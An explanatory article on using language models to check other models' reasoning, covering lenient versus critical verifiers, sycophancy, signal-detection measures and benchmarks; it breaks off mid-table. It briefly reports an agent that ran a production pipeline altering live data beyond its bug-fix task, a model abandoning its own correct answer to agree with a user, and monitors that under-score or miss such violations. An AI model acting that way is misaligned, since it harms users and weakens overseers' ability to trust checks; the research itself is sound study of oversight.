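# Language models as checkers of other models' reasoning: confirmation, criticism and model size

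## What happens when one language model checks another's work?

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. They solve problems, write software and argue for conclusions, but they make mistakes in all three, often in prose that reads as smoothly as when they are right. People cannot read everything the models produce, so developers use a second language model to check much of it. The second model receives a problem and a finished solution and judges whether the solution is right. The model that wrote the solution is called the generator (or solver, in some papers), and the model that judges it is called the verifier, or checker. One model can do both jobs if it is given different instructions for each.

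A verifier can fail by approving faulty work or by rejecting sound work. Models differ in which error they make more often, and it is not obvious how this changes with model size.

### One check from start to end

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the usual arrangement with fifteen models on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The generator receives a problem and writes a reasoning chain, the steps that lead from the problem to an answer. The verifier receives the problem, the chain and an instruction, but no answer key. It writes out its own reasoning and ends with a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect". The verifier's main instruction is to act as an impartial judge, identify any mistakes, disregard length and formatting, and explain itself before giving a verdict. The explanation comes first so that it can shape the verdict rather than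 only justify it afterwards, since a model conditions each token on the ones before it.

Take an invented problem. A baker makes 3 trays of 24 rolls. She gives a quarter of the rolls to a neighbour and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many bags does she fill? The generator writes:

1. Three trays of 24 make 72 rolls.
2. A quarter of 24 is 6, so she gives away 6 rolls.
3. 72 − 6 = 66, so 66 rolls remain.
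4. 66 ÷ 6 = 11, so she fills 11 bags.

The planted error is in step 2. The baker gives away a quarter of all 72 rolls, which is 18, and the remaining 54 fill 9 bags. The later steps look normal because 66 also divides evenly by 6.

A confirming review of this chain agrees that three times 24 is 72 and that a quarter of 24 is 6, finds the subtraction and division correct too, and gives the verdict "Correct". Its calculations are all right, but it never compares step 2 with the wording of the problem. A critical review notices that step 2 takes a quarter of 24, the number of rolls on one tray, while the problem refers to a quarter of the rolls, which step 1 calculated as 72. It then works out the correct values, 18, 54 and 9, and gives the verdict "Incorrect".

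The same model can write both kinds of review. Zhou and colleagues give a problem in which two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes. The probability that the sum is even is 13/18. A small generator, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the cases correctly but then added up all of them, including the odd sums, and concluded that the probability was 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. A stronger generator, GPT-4o, missed the case in which both people pick 2 and got 25/36, but its solution didn't contradict itself. The same verifier approved that solution and repeated its false premise that both numbers must be odd. We can't estimate how often this happens from one pair of cases, but we can rule out the simplest explanation, that the problem was too hard for the verifier.

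Zhou and colleagues also show the opposite error, in which a verifier rejects a correct solution. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. A random ball moves from Alice's bag to Bob's, and then a random ball moves back. Bob's bag holds six balls before the second move, two of them the same colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if either of those two is returned, so the probability is 1/3. A generator with only 3 billion parameters got this answer. GPT-4o, as verifier, solved the problem itself, got 1/5, and rejected the correct solution because the answers differed.

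### Answers, steps and critiques

Answer checking tests only a chain's final answer, in this case whether it is 11 bags or 9. Step checking tests whether each line is true and follows from the lines before it. The two methods give different results when a chain reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. Suppose the generator had written that a quarter of 72 is 16 and that 72 − 16 = 54. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is still 9 bags and the chain passes answer checking.

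*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that labels on single steps often reveal errors that the final answer doesn't show. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared reward models, which score solutions, trained on marks for every step, on one overall mark per solution from a large step-checking model, or on a check of the final answer alone. Each reward model then had to pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. Marks for every step gave the best results at every amount of training data tested. The overall mark also beat the answer check. The researchers attributed this to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which answer checking accepts. They added that their set of mathematics problems arguably overstates this weakness.

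Rules for checking steps also vary. In a baseline instruction from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the checker has to answer yes or no for each step, and a step counts as wrong if it rests on an earlier error. Under that rule, the baker's chain has three faulty steps, although the subtraction in step 3 and the division in step 4 are correct arithmetic. Under an instruction in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the verifier has to stop at the first error, describe it and suggest a correction, so the review would end at step 2.

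Many experiments mix the two kinds of checking. Zhou and colleagues show the verifier the whole chain but count a solution as correct whenever its final answer is correct. A verifier that correctly objects to the two cancelling slips would therefore be marked wrong.

A verdict also differs from a critique, which is a written explanation of what is wrong. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on the two as separate tasks. In one of their examples, the sum of 505,579 and 900,050 appears as 1,505,629. A verdict would only mark this answer as flawed, while the critique identifies the sixth digit from the right, which should be 4, so a reader can confirm the error in seconds. When people looked for flaws in summaries of short texts, a harder task, those who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more than those who worked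 alone.

A model's written critique of an answer and its yes/no score for whether the answer warrants one are not interchangeable. The researchers made their models critique even perfect answers, so the existence of a critique was not evidence of a fault, and they used the separate score to decide whether a critique was warranted. They also found no clear sign that larger models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. A review that mentions no fault is therefore weak evidence that the model detected none.

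### Where developers use such checks

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose among sampled answers. A generator attempts the same problem many times (64 times in Zhou and colleagues' experiments). The verifier checks every attempt and keeps only the ones it accepts, so a verifier that accepts everything changes nothing.

Grading is often easier than verifying without a reference answer, because the grader may have the correct answer to compare against. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sees the question, the reference answer and the generator's answer, and replies yes or no. The researchers withheld the generator's reasoning to avoid biasing the grader. A verifier without a reference answer cannot make this comparison. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, releases an answer only after the full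 solution passes review. A rejection lists the faulty entries and the corrections required, and any change made after approval voids it. A mistaken review can cause another round of work by rejecting a correct solution, or release a false result by approving a wrong one.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an OpenAI model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside it each day. They also point out that a few targeted checks are usually enough to show that a change is wrong, while writing a correct one can take a broad search.

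Checkers that oversee agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) read a record of actions instead of an argument. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models graded 2,904 coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10, after an editing model had inserted failures such as leaked passwords and unauthorised deletions. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the recommended cheap graders, cost 4 cents per session, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost 42. Across thousands of sessions a day, that difference is a strong reason to find out whether a small checker is good enough.

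### Model size and training

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The open models in Zhou and colleagues' study have between 2 billion and 72 billion. Companies that sell access to their models often don't disclose the number, and the researchers used a rough guess of 100 billion for GPT-4o. Customers see tiers and prices instead. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, while the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50 for that company's top tier, a hundred times the price of Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* suggests combining tiers by letting a larger model plan the work and hand subtasks to the small one.

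A tier is only a rough proxy for size. Models in different tiers may also differ in their data and training, so a comparison between a "small" and a "large" checker often compares several things at once. Saunders and colleagues' five models had different training data, so they ranked the models by how well each predicted text after training on the tasks, instead of by parameter count.

Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training turns this predictor into a usable assistant, and two of its methods are relevant to checking. In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that they are right,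 the model can learn to tell them so. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that such training amplifies sycophancy, which means agreeing with a person or source because of what they appear to believe or want, at the expense of correctness.

The other method is reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The model attempts a problem and receives 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, as *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Individual steps earn no separate reward, so the chain with the two cancelling slips would receive full reward. Because the method rewards only solving problems, any effect on the model's ability to find faults in someone else's steps is incidental.

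### Three ways to approve a wrong answer

Suppose a verifier approves the 11 bags. The verdict alone does not reveal why.

The verifier may have missed the fault: nothing in its processing registered that 24 should have been 72. It may instead have registered the mismatch and still not objected, because it needed more evidence than it had. Apollo Research's graders illustrate how different these are. In one session an agent whose task was to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, with changes to live data that were hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation and scored it 2 out of 10, on the grounds that little harm had followed, where the reference score was 8. Claude Haiku 4.5, across the study, mostly failed to flag violations at all. Both habits produce low scores. (Other models produced the reference scores too, although Apollo Research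 reports that they matched its staff's own judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand.)

Operators can change how much evidence a checker needs before it reports a problem, so a lack of reports partly reflects their choice. Trębacz and colleagues could steer their code reviewer anywhere from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. For everyday use, they chose to accept some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing.

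The third cause is deference. The checker may be told that the user also got 11, or that a famous model wrote the chain. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which a model solving a problem itself derives 360 but answers 396 because the user had suggested 396. Lack of ability cannot explain that answer, since the model had already derived the correct one.

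An experimenter can try to separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. If removing the note about the user changes the verdict, the verifier was deferring. If the verifier reports the fault when asked for every doubt, however slight, it had probably required too much evidence before reporting a fault. This second test is not conclusive, because asking for doubts may also prompt a new search that finds something the verifier had missed.

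### Two guesses about size

One guess is that larger models approve faulty work less often because they detect more of the faults. In early support of this, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. A rival guess is that larger models are better at justifying faulty work. To approve a bad step in writing, a model has to explain why the step is right, and a more capable model can write a better explanation.

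Chang argues for a version of the second guess. On 100 grade-school mathematics problems chosen for their long solutions, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 never adopted a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated, while frontier models did so 8% of the time. On 500 easier problems, GPT-3.5 did so 24% of the time. Chang explains that agreeing with a wrong hint takes the ability to rationalise it, which GPT-3.5 lacked on the hard problems. The evidence is thin because 8% of 100 problems is only eight problems, and the models were solving with a hint in view, not reviewing a finished chain. GPT-3.5 also solved only 43% of the hard set, so it may have been producing its own wrong answers instead of adopting the user's. The same paper describes strong judges that reject too much valid reasoning when the model they judge is of a different capability, which does not fit either guess well.

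Both guesses could be true. A larger verifier might catch the baker's misplaced quarter every time but still reason its way to accepting a subtler error. The generators it checks are also getting larger.

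## How is a checker's readiness to accept or reject measured?

Researchers measure a verifier's readiness to accept or reject by giving it solutions they already know to be sound or faulty and counting its verdicts on each group separately. Many solutions are needed because a single verdict reveals almost nothing about the verifier's tendency.

### Four rates

A verifier's acceptance rate on correct work is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of them it rejects. Its detection rate is the share of faulty solutions it rejects, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of them it accepts. Each pair adds up to 100%, so one rate from each pair is enough to work out all four. A detection rate alone doesn't show whether a verifier can tell faulty solutions from correct ones, because a verifier that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

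Many papers call these rates true positive, false positive and so on, but what the terms mean depends on what the researchers count as "positive". Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, count a correct solution as positive, so their false positive is a faulty solution that the checker accepts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, discuss judges that look for safety violations. They count a violation as positive, so their false positive is a harmless response that the judge flags. A high false positive rate therefore means a lenient checker in the first paper and an overcritical one in the second. The meanings of recall and precision also depend on this choice.

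### Why accuracy misleads when most work is correct

In a hypothetical example, a generator writes 10,000 solutions, 8,000 correct and 2,000 faulty, and two verifiers each check all of them.

| | Even-handed verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 77.3% | 40.1% |
| False-alarm rate | 22.7% | 4.0% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 6,187 | 7,680 |
| Faulty solutions accepted | 453 | 1,197 |
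| Accuracy | 77.3% | 84.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.3% | 68.1% |
| Precision | 93.2% | 86.5% |
| Verifier gain | 13.2 points | 6.5 points |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. With four correct solutions for every faulty one, the acceptance rate on correct work counts four times as much as the detection rate. The lenient verifier is therefore more accurate than the even-handed one, although it accepts more than twice as many faulty solutions. A verifier that accepted every solution without reading it would be 80% accurate, which is also higher than the even-handed verifier's accuracy. The ranking depends on the generator too, because the even-handed verifier would be more accurate than the lenient one if fewer than about two thirds of the solutions were correct.

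Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate on correct work and the detection rate, so sound and faulty solutions count equally however many there are of each. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, as does one that rejects everything. Collot and colleagues argue for this measure because such judges are commonly used to estimate how often different models misbehave. The share of work that a verifier flags equals its detection rate times the faulty share, plus its false-alarm rate times the sound share. If one generator produces 10 percentage points more faulty solutions than another, the gap between their flagged shares is 10 points times Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The gap would be 5.5 points with the even-handed verifier and 3.6 with the lenient one. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks verifiers by how much of a real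 difference they preserve.

The choice of measure can decide which judge a company uses. In one case, violations made up 8.3% of 1,000 responses. One judge detected 76% of them with a 15% false-alarm rate, and the other detected 57% with an 8% rate. The second judge had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

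Someone who plans to use the accepted solutions mainly needs to know what share of them are correct. This share is the precision. Lu and colleagues introduced verifier gain, which is precision minus the generator's own accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy improves when a generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt, and they found that it predicted the results of actual resampling. In the example, the lenient verifier has the higher accuracy but half the gain.

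Precision also depends on which verdict counts as "positive". If an objection counts as positive, precision is the share of objections that are justified. The order then reverses, with the even-handed verifier at 46.0% and the lenient one at 71.5%. A team that follows up only on flagged work would therefore see the lenient verifier as more reliable.

Gain doesn't reflect the work wasted when a verifier rejects correct solutions. The even-handed verifier rejects 1,813 correct solutions and the lenient one 320, so the generator needs about 1.5 attempts per accepted solution with the first and about 1.1 with the second. The difference hardly matters for short sums, but it could for a calculation that takes a day. The generator's accuracy also limits the possible gain. If it is right 95% of the time, even a perfect verifier can add only 5 percentage points, so gains measured on different generators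 aren't directly comparable.

### Separating ability from leniency

The lenient verifier finds about half as many errors as the even-handed one but is equally good at telling faulty work from sound work. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty, explains how this is possible. Applied to checking, the theory treats flagging an error as the "yes" response.

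Suppose that reading a solution gives the verifier some amount of evidence of a fault. Sound solutions produce a little, perhaps because of an unusual but valid step, and faulty ones produce more on average. The amounts vary, so the two ranges overlap, and the verifier objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in units of the spread around them. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Nobody observes the evidence directly, but if it follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of solution, the two rates determine both quantities:

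d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the even-handed verifier, z(77.3%) is 0.75 and z(22.7%) is −0.75, which gives d′ = 1.5 and c = 0. For the lenient one, z(40.1%) is −0.25 and z(4.0%) is −1.75, which gives d′ = 1.5 again but c = 1. The two verifiers have the same evidence, and the lenient one needs more of it before it objects. (Psychologists call a positive c "conservative", because the observer is slow to say yes. In checking, the conservative verifier is the lenient one.)

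Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how many solutions are faulty, but it does depend on the threshold. In the example, it drops from 77.3% to 68.1% with no loss of discrimination. It also doesn't show whether a model leans towards accepting or rejecting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to decisions about whether a model should act at all. On a test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

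A high criterion can be appropriate. Suppose both errors are equally harmful, so the verifier should object whenever a fault is more likely than not. Evidence at a distance x above the midpoint multiplies the odds of a fault by e to the power d′x. If four in five solutions are correct, the odds of a fault start at one to four, and the evidence has to multiply them by four to make them even. With d′ = 1.5, that happens at x = ln 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.92. The lenient verifier, with c = 1, is therefore close to the most accurate setting. It is too lenient only if approving bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, or if the generator makes errors more often than its threshold is suited to.

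Models don't necessarily adjust to such odds correctly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and told them how common each kind was. Models that had only been pre-trained adjusted their answers less than the stated odds justified, and most post-trained models adjusted more. The models' answers also often ranked the texts in reverse order, which makes d′ negative. Laubrock points out that a bias towards one answer can't cause this, because it shifts the threshold equally for all texts.

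### What the criterion depends on

The value of c depends on both the verifier and the test set. In the example, measured from the average for sound solutions, the lenient verifier's threshold is at 1.75 units and the average for faulty solutions is at 1.5. The midpoint between the two averages is therefore 0.75, and c is 1.75 − 0.75 = 1. If the faults were more obvious, with an average at 3 units, the threshold and the 4.0% false alarm rate would stay the same, but the midpoint would move to 1.5, the detection rate would rise to 89.4% and c would fall to 0.25. The same verifier would look very lenient on subtle faults and almost neutral on blatant ones. Although criteria can be compared between two conditions on the same test set, Dong and colleagues conclude that those from ordinary yes/no test sets can't be compared across benchmarks.

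The criterion also reflects any preference for a particular answer word. To separate this preference from reluctance to act, Dong and colleagues asked their questions in opposite forms, for example whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake. A real reluctance to act shifts both results in the same direction, while a preference for the word "No" shifts them in opposite directions. In four of the 16 models tested, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for "No". A verifier could be tested in the same way, by asking both whether a solution is correct and whether it contains an error.

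The assumption of equal spread is also doubtful. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, examined three small models that answered factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its own answer as the evidence. The spreads for right and wrong answers differed in all 42 conditions. If the same is true of checking, the simple d′ is an approximation that can change a little when only the threshold moves. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected both sensitivity and the criterion, although Cacioli had expected it to affect only the criterion. This happened partly because temperature also changed the answers being judged.

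When a verifier raises no false alarms, d′ has no finite value because z(0%) is infinite. The usual correction, which Cacioli also used, adds half a case to the number of false alarms and one case to the total, so 0 in 200 solutions becomes 0.5 in 201, or about 0.25%. With small test sets, the resulting d′ depends a lot on this correction.

### Where the test solutions come from

All of these measures need solutions of known quality, and researchers either collect errors that models made by themselves or create errors on purpose.

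*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects natural errors. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions by twelve open models to mathematics problems ranging from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest faulty step in each solution or confirmed that there was none, so they didn't have to decide whether later steps that rest on an error are also wrong. In one problem, a model had to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduced 568° to 208°, then claimed that an angle and 180° minus that angle have the same cosine. The two cosines have opposite signs, so the experts marked that step.

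Each ProcessBench solution went to three experts, and to as many as five if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts gave the same answer, and they discarded about 30%. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct ones in the easiest subset but only 47.8% of the faulty ones in the hardest. The researchers warn that some labels may still be wrong and that the discarded solutions may include especially hard ones. ProcessBench therefore probably has too few of the borderline cases in which leniency would matter most. Its faulty solutions also tend to be longer, averaging 8.6 steps in the hardest subset compared with 7.4 for correct ones, so a verifier could do slightly better than chance by rejecting longer solutions.

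The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it is low unless both are high. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this definition. A low F1 can be a sign of an extreme leaning, but it doesn't show whether the checker leans toward accepting or rejecting. In the hardest subset, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had nearly equal scores, 1.8 and 1.6, although they leaned in opposite directions. The Qwen model accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 0.9% of the faulty ones, while the Llama model accepted 0.8% of the correct solutions and found the first error in 32.0% of the faulty ones.

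These results come from majority votes over eight attempts. When the Qwen model gave a single answer, always choosing the most probable next token, it accepted only 27.8% of the same correct solutions. Accuracy on faulty solutions is a stricter measure than a detection rate, because the verifier must also name the right step. The Llama model may have rejected nearly all the faulty solutions but named the wrong step in most of them, so d′ can't be calculated from these scores.

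*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets that cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other specialist subjects, with expert notes on what is wrong in the flawed solutions. In the medical set, the errors are models' own mistakes on questions chosen because they were difficult for models. For the graduate-level science questions, experts wrote the flawed solutions. The researchers told models to insert other flaws, and people then reviewed the results and sometimes rewrote them.

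The expert notes allow two separate tests: whether the verdict is right, and whether the verifier's objection matches the expert's. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at giving the right verdict but worse at identifying the error. The best model there identified 69.1% of the errors. A detection rate would count a rejection for the wrong reason as a success. (The second test has a weakness of its own, because another language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error.)

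Recchia and colleagues score verdicts with the ordinary F1, which differs from the F1 in ProcessBench. They count correct solutions as the positive class, so their score is the harmonic mean of precision and the acceptance rate on correct solutions. On the science set, which has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions, a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.67 and one that rejected everything would score 0. The best model scored 0.80. If flawed solutions were the positive class, the scores of the two trivial verifiers would swap. This kind of F1 therefore favours verifiers that lean towards whichever verdict is counted as positive.

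When researchers plant an error, they know exactly what they changed. They can compare verdicts on a solution with and without the error while keeping its subject, length and style the same, so planted errors are well suited to measuring whether a verifier notices a particular kind of mistake. Planted errors can't show how often it will miss the mistakes that generators really make, because they may be easier to spot or of a type that no generator produces. The same caution applies to the failures inserted into Apollo Research's coding sessions, and Recchia and colleagues accept that their own method is somewhat artificial. Natural errors avoid this problem, but their labels are less certain, and they represent only the generators that made them. The solutions in ProcessBench came from models that were current in 2024, and a verifier's record on them may not carry over to the subtler errors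 of newer generators.

### When the threshold moves by itself

In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) used these tools to study a common arrangement in which one model both checks and repairs work. They tested whether a completed repair affects the next check. They took 929 correct and 929 faulty solutions from ProcessBench, matched by source, and gave them to three open models with five wordings of the instruction. Each model judged every solution eight times, because a slightly greater reluctance to object might not show in a single verdict. The models had to answer in a fixed format without a separate reasoning phase.

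In the main condition, the verifier's context included an earlier exchange in which the same model had audited a different solution and then corrected it. The new request was identical, character for character. As a control, the researchers used an exchange of the same length in which the model only restated a problem in its own words. They ran these conditions on all the faulty solutions and on 465 of the correct ones.

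| Verifier | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | d′ | c | Change in false alarms after audit and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | 90.8% | 2.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 to −4.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | 90.1% | 2.0 | −0.3 | −3.6 to −6.4 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | 96.9% | 1.4 | −1.2 | −6.3 to −11.5 points |

The rates are for the models with no earlier exchange, under the main wording, and d′ and c are calculated from them with the formulas above. The last column gives the range over the five wordings, relative to the control. Ministral has the highest detection rate but the poorest discrimination. It catches nearly every fault because it objects to most solutions, including seven in ten sound ones.

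The audit and repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording. With Ministral and the main wording, the false-alarm rate fell from 69.1% to 62.6% when the model had done the earlier work itself, while its detection rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7%. By the formulas, c rose from about −1.18 to −1.02, and d′ barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40. c moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and 13 of these shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but no change in d′ did. The study could still have missed a small improvement in discrimination, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't claim that discrimination stayed exactly the same. The uncertainty in d′ is twice as large as in c, because c is half a sum and d′ is a full difference, and 13 of the 15 estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive.

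One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's original false alarms to check whether the lost objections had merit. He judged 41 to be wrong and 8 to be defensible on a stricter reading of the solution. In the remaining case, ProcessBench seemed to have labelled a faulty solution as correct. In one of the wrong objections, Ministral correctly calculated that 5 trees × 6 lemons a year × 10 years makes 300 but still faulted the step for its handling of units. None of the 21 objections to arithmetic or algebra was defensible, compared with 7 of the 20 objections to logic. These judgements come from one person and cover only one model and one wording, but they suggest that most of Ministral's false alarms were real mistakes rather than disputes over the labels.

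Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore consider the shift beneficial in this setting. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, though only six of the increases remained statistically significant after correction. The shift looks less favourable when measured by verifier gain. If the generator is right 80% of the time, Ministral's rates imply that precision would fall slightly, from 97.6% to 97.2%, while the share of solutions accepted would rise from 25% to 31%. This would be slightly worse for users who only want the accepted answers to be right, but it would save money for those who pay for every unnecessary repair.

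It is unclear why an earlier repair has this effect. A model might repeat the verdict already in its context, since the Qwen models had found nothing wrong in most of their earlier audits. But when Ministral had reported and corrected a real error in the earlier exchange, its false alarms fell by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the wording. The other two models showed no consistent difference. The test largely failed for Qwen3.6-27B, because 37 of its 50 supposed repairs still ended by declaring the work correct.

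The effect persisted when the two Qwen models could reason before answering. With reasoning, their false-alarm rate without an earlier exchange fell to about 6%, and the audit and repair lowered it by a further 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points relative to the control. The criterion again became more lenient and d′ did not change, but balanced accuracy no longer improved detectably. The main analysis excluded two Gemma models because their false-alarm rates hardly changed even when they were told explicitly to be lenient or strict. In one of them, Gemma-4-31B, the audit and repair raised the false-alarm rate by 1.6 percentage points.

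## Do language models accept too much when they check?

Ministral rejected seven in ten sound solutions, but most models in two larger comparisons approved nearly all the good work they read and much of the bad. In a third comparison, 19 models had to write checking programs instead of reading the work, and all 19 rejected too much.

### Feedback on school programs

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested models as judges of feedback on beginners' code. They asked each of 14 models to correct 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and to comment on particular lines. A comment was invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Human experts labelled every comment from six of the models. All 14 models then acted as judges. Each saw the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version and the test results,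 and had to list the student's mistakes before classifying the comments.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but detected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. Jain and colleagues call this combination of high acceptance and low detection agreeableness bias, a term that describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. The instructions attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged deference, although they also included a warning that the comments might be invalid. The study didn't test the judges without that attribution.

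Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so the judges' overall accuracy was still high. The formulas for discrimination and the criterion give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.2 for a judge that accepts exactly 96% of valid comments and detects exactly 25% of invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate, 53.5%, and the lowest acceptance rate on valid comments, 83.8%. Its d′ is also about 1.1, but its c is only about 0.4. It was about as good as a typical judge at telling valid comments from invalid ones, but it caught more than twice as many invalid comments because it objected more readily.

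Because so few comments are invalid, a threshold of about 2.3 would give the highest number of correct verdicts, which is even more lenient than a typical judge's threshold. But a judge that accepts three quarters of the invalid comments is too lenient for a school that wants to protect students from wrong advice.

### Correcting the estimate

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate the share of a new model's comments that are valid, without paying people to label them. The share that a judge accepts is an unreliable estimate. For Qwen Coder Plus, whose true share was 92.8%, the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The largest error, 17.6 percentage points, came from a judge that was too strict. A judge that accepted every comment would have overestimated the share by only 7.2 points.

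The researchers first tried a majority vote, in which a comment counted as valid if at least eight of the 14 judges accepted it. The largest error was 14.8 points, partly because 9.7% of the judgements were missing or in an unusable format and so couldn't count towards the eight. After the researchers repaired most of these, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. They then tried a minority veto, in which a comment counted as invalid if at least four judges rejected it. The veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points on the repaired data and was much less sensitive to missing judgements.

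The veto is better at estimating quality than at finding bad comments. It detected 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. In 1,000 comments, of which 75 are invalid, it would reject about 42 valid comments and accept about 52 invalid ones, so students would still see most of the bad advice. But the two errors nearly cancel, which makes the estimated share of valid comments only about 1 percentage point too high. The researchers used human labels to find that four was the best number of votes, so the method still depends on some labelling.

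Their second method estimates the share of a generator's comments that are valid from the share a judge accepts and that judge's error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and it accepts 94% of a new generator's comments. If g is the share of those comments that are valid, then 0.94 = 0.96g + 0.75(1 − g), so g = (0.94 − 0.75) ÷ (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. With a single judge, this estimate is fragile because the denominator is small, and an error of 1 percentage point in the share accepted changes g by almost 5 points. Jain and colleagues instead used regression to find the values that best fit equations of this form across all 196 pairs of judges and generators, with a penalty for departing from the human labels.

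Without any labels, the regression had a largest error of 15.8 points. Labels for one generator made it as accurate as the best vote. With labels for five generators, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every generator, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption. If a new generator makes subtler mistakes, the judges will miss more of them and the method will overestimate its quality. The correction also leaves the individual verdicts unchanged, so a teacher can't use it to decide which comments to remove.

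### Agents that report success

Leniency is harder to justify when most of the work is faulty. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of computer-use agents, which click and type in browsers, phone apps and desktop programs. The agents succeeded in 440 cases and failed in 579. Three people labelled each record independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The judges read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step and saw the last five screenshots.

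The researchers compared each judge's success recall (the share of successful runs it accepted) with its fail recall (the share of failed runs it detected). Of the 27 judges, 23 leaned lenient, with higher success recall than fail recall. A small group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, leaned strict. Success recall averaged about 93% and fail recall about 77%.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures detected | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures detected, hard set |
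|---|---|---|---|---|
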